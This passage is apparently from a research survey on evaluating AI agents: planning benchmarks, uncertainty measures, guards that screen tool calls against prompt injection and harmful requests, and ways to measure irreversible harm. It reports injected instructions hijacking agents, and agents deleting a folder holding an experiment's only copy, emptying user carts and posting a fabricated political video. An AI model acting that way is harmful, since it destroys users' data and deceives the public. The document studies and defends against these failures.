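A failed run doesn't show whether the agent had a bad plan or carried out a good one badly. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests only the plan, using 4,209 cases across 22 domains. In 1,109 cases, a model writes a full plan with all its tool calls before anything runs. In another 900, it sees a partly completed run and gives the next one to three actions. The rest add irrelevant tools, break a tool the model needs or make the task impossible. A model judge marks each plan as correct or incorrect and notes which of six kinds of error it contains, including logic errors, broken constraints and invented facts.

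All 12 models did better on next actions than on full plans, but the gap varied. GPT-5 got 77.4% of next actions and 74.5% of full plans right, while GPT-4o got 57.6% and 19.5%. For a weaker model, then, a good score on single steps is weak evidence that the steps form a workable plan. Irrelevant tools also reduced correctness more on full plans, where GPT-5 fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, than on next actions, where it fell from 85.3% to 78.7%.

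The impossible tasks are the closest thing here to a test for false premises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 72% of the tasks with contradictory requirements, but only 19% of those that lacked necessary information and 16% of those from which Sun and colleagues had removed a necessary tool. In most of the remaining cases, it presumably made a plan that relied on something it did not have. GPT-5 was much better at noticing a missing tool (75%) but noticed missing information only 40% of the time.

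Sun and colleagues also tested whether better plans lead to better results. Gemini 3 Pro criticized a plan, the original model revised it, and an agent carried it out. With GPT-4o on τ²-Bench, the share of correct plans rose from 35.0% to 65.5%, while the average task reward rose from 0.56 to 0.63. Results improved for all three models tested on both benchmarks, so the plan scores do reflect something relevant to task performance. The reward may have risen much less than the plan scores because the agents had trouble carrying out the plans, or because the revisions did more to satisfy the judge than to help with the task. Model judges have missed large effects before, as in Gurram's experiment with wrong arguments.

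### Using the agent's own uncertainty

Labelling thousands of steps is slow, and a developer can't have people label a run while it is happening. An alternative is to measure how sure the model is of each step and treat doubt as a warning. One common measure is perplexity. For a response of n tokens, where pⱼ is the probability that the model gave to token j,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pⱼ).

Lower perplexity means the model is more certain. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1, and at 0.5 it is 2.

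*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent chooses between answering directly, calling a tool, asking the user and saying that it can't help. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, right decisions tended to have lower perplexity, a measure of uncertainty, than wrong ones. After reinforcement learning that rewarded right decisions, the model's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 72.5%, but the share of its wrong decisions made with low uncertainty rose from 34.5% to 70.2%. This made its confidence much less useful for detecting errors.

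The proposed remedy, TRUST, gives a larger reward when the model is more certain of the right decision than of a wrong one. It restored much of the separation and raised accuracy to 80.8%. The model gave fewer unjustified direct answers than after ordinary training (5.1% against 24.8%) but made more unsupported tool calls (17.8% against 5.7%). That may be worse overall for an agent whose tools can delete things.

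*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that well-calibrated confidence at each step gives little information about the chance that the whole run succeeds. One reason is that errors can cluster, as they did in the software-engineering runs described earlier. Two agents that get the same share of steps right, with equally well-calibrated confidence, can therefore differ in how often they finish a run without an error.

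*Last Step Matters* (2026) argues that uncertainty early in a long research task does not predict failure. It cites an earlier result from the household game ALFWorld, where confidence at the final step separated successes from failures better than average confidence over all steps (0.913 against 0.783, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* objects that a score from the final step arrives too late. Such a score may be acceptable for deciding whether to try a question again, but it can't prevent a harmful deletion at step 12 of 20.

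Several methods make more use of the earlier steps. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) describes SAUP, which weights each step's uncertainty by the agent's situation, and UProp, which separates uncertainty about the current decision from uncertainty inherited from previous ones. *TRACER* (2026) reports that a model can stay confident while it loops or misuses tools. It therefore scores the risk of each step as the largest of four signals: how surprising the text is, how much the agent repeats itself, how poorly its actions fit the tools' outputs, and how much the agent and the user misunderstand each other.

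Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, suggests lowering confidence when a tool's reply contradicts what the model expected:

cₜ = δ · cₜʳᵃʷ + (1 − δ) · cₜ₋₁ · γ.

Here cₜ is the confidence at step t, cₜʳᵃʷ is the confidence read from that step's own text, δ sets the weight of the new step, and γ is close to 1 if the last reply was as expected and smaller if it wasn't. If δ = 0.4 and the confidence is 0.9 in both steps, an expected reply (γ = 1) leaves cₜ at 0.90, and a surprising one (γ = 0.3) lowers it to 0.52. Mao has not yet tested this on agents. Mao plans to sort replies into broad types such as success and error, so γ would stay close to 1 if a tool deleted the wrong snapshot and returned the success that the agent expected.

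All of these methods measure doubt, or signs of trouble that resemble it, so they provide little signal when an agent is sure of something false. That is the known or likely fault in most of the losses described earlier. Having the agent look things up may not help either. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* cites a finding that tools for gathering evidence made agents overconfident, while tools for verification could reduce the problem.

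### Newer models and longer runs

The scorers discussed so far are at least a generation behind the best models of December 2026, and most of the traces are short. Rahman and colleagues turned their labelled traces into a harder test, TRAVERSE, with 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps. The software-engineering and terminal runs average about 30 steps. Six models had to identify the exact step where each failed run first went wrong.

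| Judge | Software engineering | Terminal | Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the top score on AgentProcessBench, 65.8%, but scored only 12.1% and 32.2% on the two kinds of long run. These results don't conflict, because AgentProcessBench has shorter traces and also gives credit for recognizing a trace with no errors. The judges often came close to the right step. GPT-5.5, for example, was within three steps of it in 48.7% of the software-engineering runs. That could be good enough for a person who is debugging, but a harmless listing and a deletion can easily be three steps apart.

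Rahman and colleagues say that judges find it much easier to tell whether a run went wrong at all, with F1 scores of up to 69.9% on software engineering and 88.2% on terminal tasks. But about half of the software-engineering runs and three quarters of the terminal runs had failed, so flagging every run as failed would score 67.5% and 85.7%. Only GPT-5.5 beat this baseline on software engineering, by about two points. The judges clearly beat it only on the short science runs.

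Training also helps verifiers choose among agents' attempts. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, on such labels and used it to choose among existing attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0. The attempts Scout chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for those Gemini 3.1 Pro chose and 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. Scout's advantage was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where the corresponding rates were 78.0%, 75.8% and 75.6%. Most of Scout's training traces came from terminal tasks.

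Another benchmark from September 2026, *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026), shows that final results can hide weaknesses in the process. Models had to diagnose and repair faulty plans in which several tool calls run in parallel. On the easier level, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 94.8% of the tasks and GPT-4o mini 89.3%, but they scored only 69.2 and 42.0 out of 100 for process quality. Most models were also better at explaining errors than fixing them. GPT-5.2 scored 81.8 for diagnosis and 41.2 for the new plan. Completion rates were probably high despite this uneven work because simulated tools make it easy to try again.

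### Labels inside the reasoning

Most of these methods score a whole turn, so you can't tell from a −1 which inference in the turn failed. ReCEval scores individual inferences, but it performs poorly on reasoning about code.

A few studies from late 2026 examine the reasoning of newer models. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 2,857 failed attempts by Gemma, Kimi and Qwen models and assigned any of 17 error codes. One code marks a visible reasoning step that conflicts with the evidence or a verified reference. Each code applies to a whole attempt, so it can show that faulty reasoning occurred but not how many inferences were faulty.

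*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the correctness of steps. It tests agents on visual puzzles that they solve in a web browser by clicking and dragging. The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%, while people solved 94.1%. To study the effect of long reasoning, Ding and colleagues took all 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B on one set of the puzzles. They chose these open models so that they could read the full reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the wrong belief that led to each failure and traced what happened to that belief. One of the researchers checked 50 attempts and agreed with 92% of the labels.

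In 68% of attempts, the decisive wrong belief appeared within the first two turns. The models questioned it at least once in 89.4% of attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%. In 58 attempts, a model worked out most or all of the correct solution, and in 36 of those it went back to its first idea. One model calculated where a falling block would land, stated the answer and then submitted a different cell because it was unsure how far the block had to fall. In 74% of attempts, the reasoning included at least one detail that was not on the screen and that seemed to support the wrong belief.

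This study is valuable because it follows one false premise through many inferences, which turn labels can't do. But the 7.5% isn't the rate at which these models correct false beliefs, because Ding and colleagues looked only at failures. An attempt in which the model dropped a wrong belief in time would usually have succeeded and so been left out. They also assumed, after reading a sample, that each failure results from one wrong belief. Outside researchers can't do the same study on GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI's interface returns only a summary of the reasoning.

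### What a "wrong" label covers

Step accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Fan and colleagues' scheme gives −1 both to an agent that repeats a failed search unchanged and to one that deletes a table it should have kept. A scorer that catches nine pointless searches but misses the one deletion therefore gets a higher step accuracy than a scorer that catches the deletion but misses the searches.

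Rahman and colleagues use a stricter definition. They count a step as an error only if it is a decision that changes the state of the task, is wrong on the evidence available at the time, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. This sensibly excludes most wasted searches, but it could also exclude some of the worst steps. One of their agents ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. A deletion like that brings the agent closer to finishing its task, so it might not meet the third condition for an error.

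In the invented trace, turns 3, 4 and 5 are all labeled −1. If the agent had stopped after turn 4, the user would still have the snapshot.

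## Measuring how dangerous a step error is

Whether a step is wrong and whether a call is unsafe are separate questions, but research on agents often merges them. Fan and colleagues, for example, use one label for both misread tool outputs and policy breaches.

A step can be wrong without being dangerous. In one trace from a safety benchmark, a user wants a video about nature. The agent assumes that the image tool's path argument is for the location where the new picture will be saved, but it is for the location of an existing picture to start from. Three calls in a row fail because of this false assumption, and nothing outside the model changes.

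A call can also be dangerous without faulty reasoning behind it. In another trace from the same source, the user asks the agent to make a fake video of two politicians talking and post it on X as real. The agent makes an image, turns it into a video and writes the post, as asked. The benchmark rates the final call "significantly unsafe". The agent's one error, giving the wrong folder for the video, could only have made the post less harmful.

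*AgentHazard* (2026) tests agents on tasks where each action looks plausible on its own and the harm comes only from combining them, much like the archive deletions described earlier.

### Judging a call before it runs

Both video traces come from TS-Bench, a benchmark for guards. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, define a guard's task as computing

yₜ = f(aₜ, Hₜ, u, T),

where aₜ is the agent's proposed action with its reasoning, Hₜ is the record of earlier actions and observations, u is the user's request and T is the list of tool descriptions. The output yₜ is safe, controversial or unsafe.

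The test set has 7,188 labelled calls from three existing safety benchmarks. AgentHarm contributes openly harmful requests, while Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo contribute injected instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B-A3B generated the traces.

TS-Bench's labels depend mainly on whose purpose a call serves. In the AgentDojo part, a call is unsafe if it carries out an injected task and changes something in the environment, and safe if it serves the user's own harmless task. Under these rules, the mistaken deletion of snapshot B would be labeled safe, because the user's request was legitimate and nobody had tampered with it. A high score on TS-Bench therefore shows that a guard can recognize malice, but gives little evidence about whether it can catch an honest mistake.

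Mou and colleagues also trained their own guard, TS-Guard, from a 7-billion-parameter model. It judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack and whether the call is safe, and each judgment counts for a third of the training reward. The table shows the share of unsafe calls that each of four guards caught, then the share of safe calls that it wrongly flagged (the false-alarm rate). Controversial calls count as unsafe. The false-alarm rates are calculated from Mou and colleagues' published accuracy, recall and label counts.

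| Guard | AgentHarm | Agent Security Bench | AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 96% / 78% | 60% / 29% | 100% / 62% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 81% / 18% | 15% / 8% | 22% / 4% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 96% / 91% | 52% / 37% | 97% / 54% |
| TS-Guard | 97% / 46% | 94% / 4% | 89% / 7% |

GPT-4o caught every unsafe call in the AgentDojo part, but it also flagged most of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues suggest that an injected instruction anywhere in the history can set off some guards, even if the agent ignores it. TS-Guard does much better on injection, but on AgentHarm it flagged nearly half of the safe calls, perhaps because the harmless requests there resemble the harmful ones, as the two video tasks do. Its F1 score on that part is still 90%, so F1 alone does not show this problem.

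The results also depend on whether the middle rating, "controversial", counts as an alarm. If it doesn't, TS-Guard catches only 53% of the unsafe calls in the AgentDojo part.

Catching an unsafe tool call is only useful if it prevents harm and still lets the agent complete its task. Mou and colleagues compared two ways of using TS-Guard with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
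| --- | --- | --- |
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Stop the run after an alarm | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Give the agent the guard's analysis and let it continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Letting the agent continue was almost as safe as stopping it and doubled the number of tasks it completed. The gain over having no guard probably arose because injected tasks had often distracted GPT-4o. Fewer attacks succeeded against an unguarded Qwen2.5-14B agent on this benchmark, and adding the guard cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.8% while barely changing task completion.

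The guard's explanation also helps the agent resist attacks. Indirect attacks from Agent Security Bench succeeded against the Qwen agent 86.5% of the time with no guard, 26.0% when the agent received only a safety rating, and 7.0% when it received the full analysis.

### Training a guard to raise fewer false alarms

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, tried to reduce false alarms directly. Their 4-billion-parameter guard gives a safe or unsafe verdict and separately reports whether the context contains a source of risk, so it can detect a planted instruction and still classify the call as safe if the agent ignored that instruction. It also identifies the type of risk and, where relevant, the unsafe step.

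The training data comes from a generator that writes a trace with one designated unsafe action. The generator then keeps everything before that action and rewrites the rest in two safe versions, one where the agent declines and one where it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. A separate harmless trace uses the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

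After initial training on this data, the guard correctly classified 91.1% of unsafe examples but only 69.3% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning that gives more weight to whichever group the guard is currently classifying less accurately. Accuracy fell to 86.4% on unsafe examples and rose to 78.4% on safe ones, so the guard missed more unsafe examples but raised fewer false alarms.

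On the AgentDojo part of TS-Bench, StepGuard's accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 93.9% for GPT-5.4 and 91.7% for TS-Guard. Guards built for agents are not better on every test, though. On the AgentHarm part, excluding the controversial cases, StepGuard scored 73.8%, while Llama Guard 3, a filter for harmful text, scored 82.2%.

Zheng and colleagues then put each guard in front of an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AgentDyn, one of the three benchmarks, has longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful.

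| Measure | No guard | TS-Guard | StepGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | 25.1% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 89.7% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn, attacks that succeeded | 21.2% | 13.8% | 9.3% |
| AgentDyn, tasks completed | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm, malicious score | 22.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks completed | 70.9% | 58.4% | 52.8% |

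Zheng and colleagues report that, on average across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, attack success fell by 77.3% and task completion fell by 2.8 points. On AgentHarm, completion of the harmless tasks fell by 18 points, which many users would find unacceptable.

The study's error analysis may be its most informative part. Zheng and colleagues read all 575 of StepGuard's mistakes on single calls and whole traces, and assigned each a main cause. Three causes each accounted for 17.5% of the 268 misses: misunderstanding a tool's effects or missing a malicious tool, breaches of authorization or privacy, and risk that spread over several steps. Together they made up just over half of the misses. Failing to notice malicious intent was slightly more common than any one of them, at 19.8%.

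A guard would need the same abilities to prevent the accidents described earlier. Judging the Prisma command required knowing that a tool named "diff" could empty a database. For the PocketOS deletion, it required knowing what the token permitted and what depended on the volume.

In 43.6% of the 307 false alarms, StepGuard flagged a legitimate use of a sensitive tool. In another 20.8%, it misclassified poor work, such as an inefficient plan, as a safety risk.

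### Benchmarks that measure different dangers

*SafeToolBench* takes a similar approach but judges a whole plan instead of one call. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write its 1,200 risky instructions and the tool calls that would carry them out, in 16 domains such as banking and healthcare. The possible harms are privacy leaks, property damage, physical injury, and bias or offence.

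Their method has a model score the plan for risk:

S = U + max(T + C).

U is the risk in the user's instruction. For each call, T is the risk of the tool itself and C is the risk of using it with the values in that call. The formula takes the maximum over the calls, so one dangerous call is enough to make the plan dangerous. The method flags any plan that scores above 10. With GPT-4o as the judge, it flagged 83.0% of plans that used several apps and 80.7% of those that used one. Simply asking GPT-4o whether the instruction was risky caught 71.5% and 70.3%, respectively.

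One of the misses was a request to set the air conditioning to 0 degrees overnight. Such a request doesn't look malicious, but it is dangerous because an ordinary argument has an extreme value. This makes it more like a typical step error than most of TS-Bench. But Xia and colleagues' benchmark includes only risky instructions, so it can't measure false alarms, and a judge that flagged everything would score 100%.

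In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) used 12 models and four benchmarks to test whether an agent's score on one safety benchmark predicts its score on others. AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure susceptibility to indirect prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks rules under pressure to meet a target. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean less safe behavior.

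| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree and 0 when they show no overall agreement, was 0.10 (p = 0.94). So the study found no evidence that the four benchmarks rank models similarly.

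The benchmarks measure different things, so this doesn't mean they are bad. Two features of the data also weaken the comparison. Ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark barely ranks them. Every AgentDojo attack succeeded against three recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which is hard to reconcile with the low rates in the tests described earlier. Li and colleagues take the similar rankings across AgentDojo's workspaces as a sign that the vulnerability is real, but a fault in the test setup could also produce that similarity.

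None of the four scores is much use to someone deploying an agent to delete snapshots. The relevant danger is an honest mistake, and measuring it requires tracing the mistake to any damage it causes.

### From step errors to lasting damage

The following measure is an illustration rather than an established standard. It multiplies four quantities:

irreversible harms per run = e × c × s × i.

Here e is the number of step errors per run, c is the share of those errors that lead the agent to propose a consequential call, s is the share of those calls that are not repaired or blocked in time, and i is the share of the executed calls whose effects cannot be undone. Suppose an agent does the snapshot task 1,000 times, with a guard checking each deletion.

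| Stage | Count | Share of the stage before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 1,000 | – |
| Step errors | 80 | 0.08 per run |
| Wrong deletions proposed | 32 | 40% |
| Wrong deletions executed, after the guard blocks 24 | 8 | 25% |
| Irreversible losses | 2 | 25% |

The product is 0.08 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.002, or two irreversible losses per 1,000 runs. The other 48 errors led to no deletion, perhaps because the agent corrected the date on the next line or was only listing files. The company had another copy in six of the eight executed deletions. An error and its consequences should count as one event here, as in Duan and colleagues' event labels.

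Each share applies only to the cases left after the previous stage, so it isn't safe to multiply an error rate from one study by a recovery rate from another and a guard's detection rate from a third. A guard that blocks 90% of injected calls may block a much smaller share of deletions caused by a mistaken belief about who owns the account.

For the same reason, reducing step errors may not reduce harm. Suppose a better model makes 40 errors instead of 80, but the 40 that disappear are all obvious date slips that the agent would have corrected or the guard would have blocked. The eight wrong deletions and the two losses would remain. Keeping a second copy of every snapshot would make both losses recoverable without changing the agent's reasoning.

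The measure leaves out harm that involves no step error, such as when a user deliberately asks for a harmful video. A full assessment would have to count those cases separately.

### Is there data to fill it in?

Calculating the measure from published data would require traces with a correctness label on each step and a separate harm label on each tool call. A search found no published benchmark with both kinds of label.

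Some projects come close to measuring how dangerous a step error is, but they label whole traces rather than individual steps. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) labels the source of an error, such as a wrong argument or a misread observation, separately from its impact, such as a privacy leak or no impact at all. This is the right distinction, but each trace gets only one pair of labels. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the 400 traces and their labels, no people validated them, and the paper presents the set as a demonstration rather than a public benchmark. *ATBench* (2026) also records one main failure mode and one main real-world harm for each unsafe trace. Labels for whole traces can't show how many other step errors caused no harm.

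Rahman and colleagues' traces include unsafe actions and, for most steps, correctness labels. A useful start would be to count how many of the unsafe actions are also labeled wrong.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) provides the best measurement of harm after ordinary failures. It examines recorded runs of agents that write code in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps such as shopping and email. An agent may submit a block of code that adds an item to a cart, creates an address and places an order. If the order fails, the first two steps have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the block and runs it again.

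Trofimov and Novikov sampled 200 such failures across ten models and compared the databases before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. In 143 cases, they could confirm from the records that part of the block had taken effect and determine what happened next. The agent's further actions did harm in 30 of these. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a harm rate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. By model, the counts were 8 of 24 for GPT-4 Turbo, 6 of 22 for GPT-4o and 11 of 77 for gpt-oss-20b.

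Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an effect, for example by ordering something twice. The rest deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as buying the wrong product. In three cases, gpt-oss-20b emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run. Across the whole sample, including failures that couldn't be confirmed from the databases, 49 of 51 harmful recoveries left the damage in place at the end.

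These figures cover only the later part of the chain, because they start from a failed block of code rather than a wrong inference, and Trofimov and Novikov don't claim that the failure alone caused the harm. But their method of comparing the final state with what the task allowed is a good model for labelling harm, because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of events. The method still needs checking, since their software at first skipped large tables, which hid every change to a shopping cart, and seven runs initially looked harmless because they had written to tables that the snapshots didn't cover.

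### Restarting from the same point

Even traces labeled for both step errors and harm couldn't prove that the errors caused the harm, because hard tasks might produce both more errors and more dangerous calls. An experiment can distinguish between these two explanations.

Take a run of the snapshot task and stop it just before the agent compares the dates. Make many copies of the trace and of the environment. In one arm, the next sentence says that 12 June is after the cut-off. In the other, it says that 12 June is before the cut-off. Then let the agent continue, and count the harmful calls in each arm:

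effect = P(harmful call | wrong step) − P(harmful call | correct step).

If the agent deletes snapshot B in 60 of 200 runs after the wrong sentence and in 4 of 200 after the correct one, the wrong sentence raises the chance of deletion by 28 percentage points. The 4 deletions after the correct sentence matter because they show that the agent sometimes deletes B for other reasons.

Gurram's paired experiment had this form, but it changed a tool call's argument instead of a sentence of reasoning and ran each version once. The safe and unsafe versions in StepGuard's training data also branch from a shared beginning, but Zheng and colleagues used them to train a guard rather than to measure an effect. To identify the earliest step that directly caused a failure, annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) imagine what would have happened otherwise instead of running the alternative. This takes far fewer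 resources and may often give the right answer, but it relies on their judgment.

The restart design assumes that the agent's written reasoning is faithful. Editing a sentence changes what the model reads next, but not the hidden computation that led to the mistake. If the written reasoning is unfaithful, the same underlying mistake may still cause the agent to delete B equally often in both arms. A null result would therefore show only that the edited sentence doesn't affect how often the agent deletes B.

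The wrong sentence should also be one that the model might have written, because models may catch an artificial error that they would have let pass in their own words. Researchers can sample the step many times, without editing, until the model produces both correct and wrong versions, and then restart from those. An arm with a harmless paraphrase also helps, because editing can itself disturb the model. Even a neutral sentence sometimes did so in Okcu and colleagues' maze.

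Some practical limits remain. Outside researchers can't edit reasoning that a developer keeps encrypted. The environment must also start in the same state every time, which is hard with live services. Even in AppWorld, which allows exact replay in principle, only 179 of the 200 recorded episodes passed all of Trofimov and Novikov's consistency checks when repeated.

### How many clean runs are enough?

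Severe harms are rare in ordinary use, so a short test can easily miss them. If the true rate of harm is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If n runs produce no harm, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful runs is below about 3/n. A hundred harmless runs therefore give an upper limit of about 3%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one run is harmful, the tester needs about 4,750 runs in total to support the same claim.

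Published tests are often much smaller. Most models in Li and colleagues' comparison fell for no attacks in 50 InjecAgent cases, and the confidence interval for those models still reaches 7%. (The 3/n rule gives 6%; the small difference comes from a different formula.)

The worked example also has too few losses to give a precise rate. Two losses in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per 1,000, so a fall from two losses to one on the next test would be very weak evidence of improvement. Comparing two systems takes even more runs. A tester needs about 2,300 runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harmful calls from 2% to 1%. When Trofimov and Novikov restarted 17 failed episodes with and without safeguards against repeated calls, each full set produced between 5 and 7 harmful recoveries, which is too close to tell whether the safeguards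 had any effect.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Running 30 tasks 100 times each gives 3,000 runs, but these may provide little evidence about other tasks. Even a rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 1,000 harmful runs a year for a service that handles a million runs a year.

Restarting helps here because it concentrates the runs where harm is likely. In the worked example, 2 of 80 step errors led to an irreversible loss. Restarting ten times from each error would give 800 continuations and about 20 losses, enough to roughly estimate the share of errors that lead to such a loss. The tester would then multiply that share by the error rate from the original 1,000 runs. Because the ten continuations from each error are not independent, they provide less information than 800 separate errors would.

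### Weighing severity against false alarms

A count of irreversible losses gives the same weight to an old test snapshot and a company's only customer database. Each harm can be weighted by its severity before adding them up, but the result can then depend on the weights. Suppose one agent causes 20 reversible deletions and 1 irreversible one, while another causes 2 of each. The second agent looks safer if an irreversible deletion counts less than 18 times as much as a reversible one, and the first looks safer if it counts more. For example, the totals are 30 and 22 at a weight of 10, but 120 and 202 at a weight of 100.

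Li and colleagues found that only 2 of 40 benchmarks use severity weights. TS-Bench has three levels, but its middle level mixes severity with uncertainty, covering both attack tools that do limited damage and ordinary searches that might help a malicious user. Reporting the number of harms in each severity class seems better than reporting a single total, since readers can then apply their own weights.

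A measure of harm needs to be paired with a measure of false alarms, or an agent that does nothing will get the best score. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only safety, not whether the agent does its job.

Because most calls are correct, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose the agent in the worked example also proposes five correct deletions in each of its 1,000 runs. If the guard wrongly flags 7% of these, as TS-Guard did on AgentDojo, it stops 350 correct deletions along with the 24 wrong ones, and only about one alarm in 16 is genuine. A person who has to review every alarm may soon start approving the flagged deletions without looking.

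Simple rules have the same problem. Trofimov and Novikov considered blocking any call that repeats an earlier one with the same content. This rule would have blocked every harmful call in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared calls. But in 30 episodes, most of them harmless, it would also have blocked calls the task required, such as putting a product back in the cart after a rejected order.
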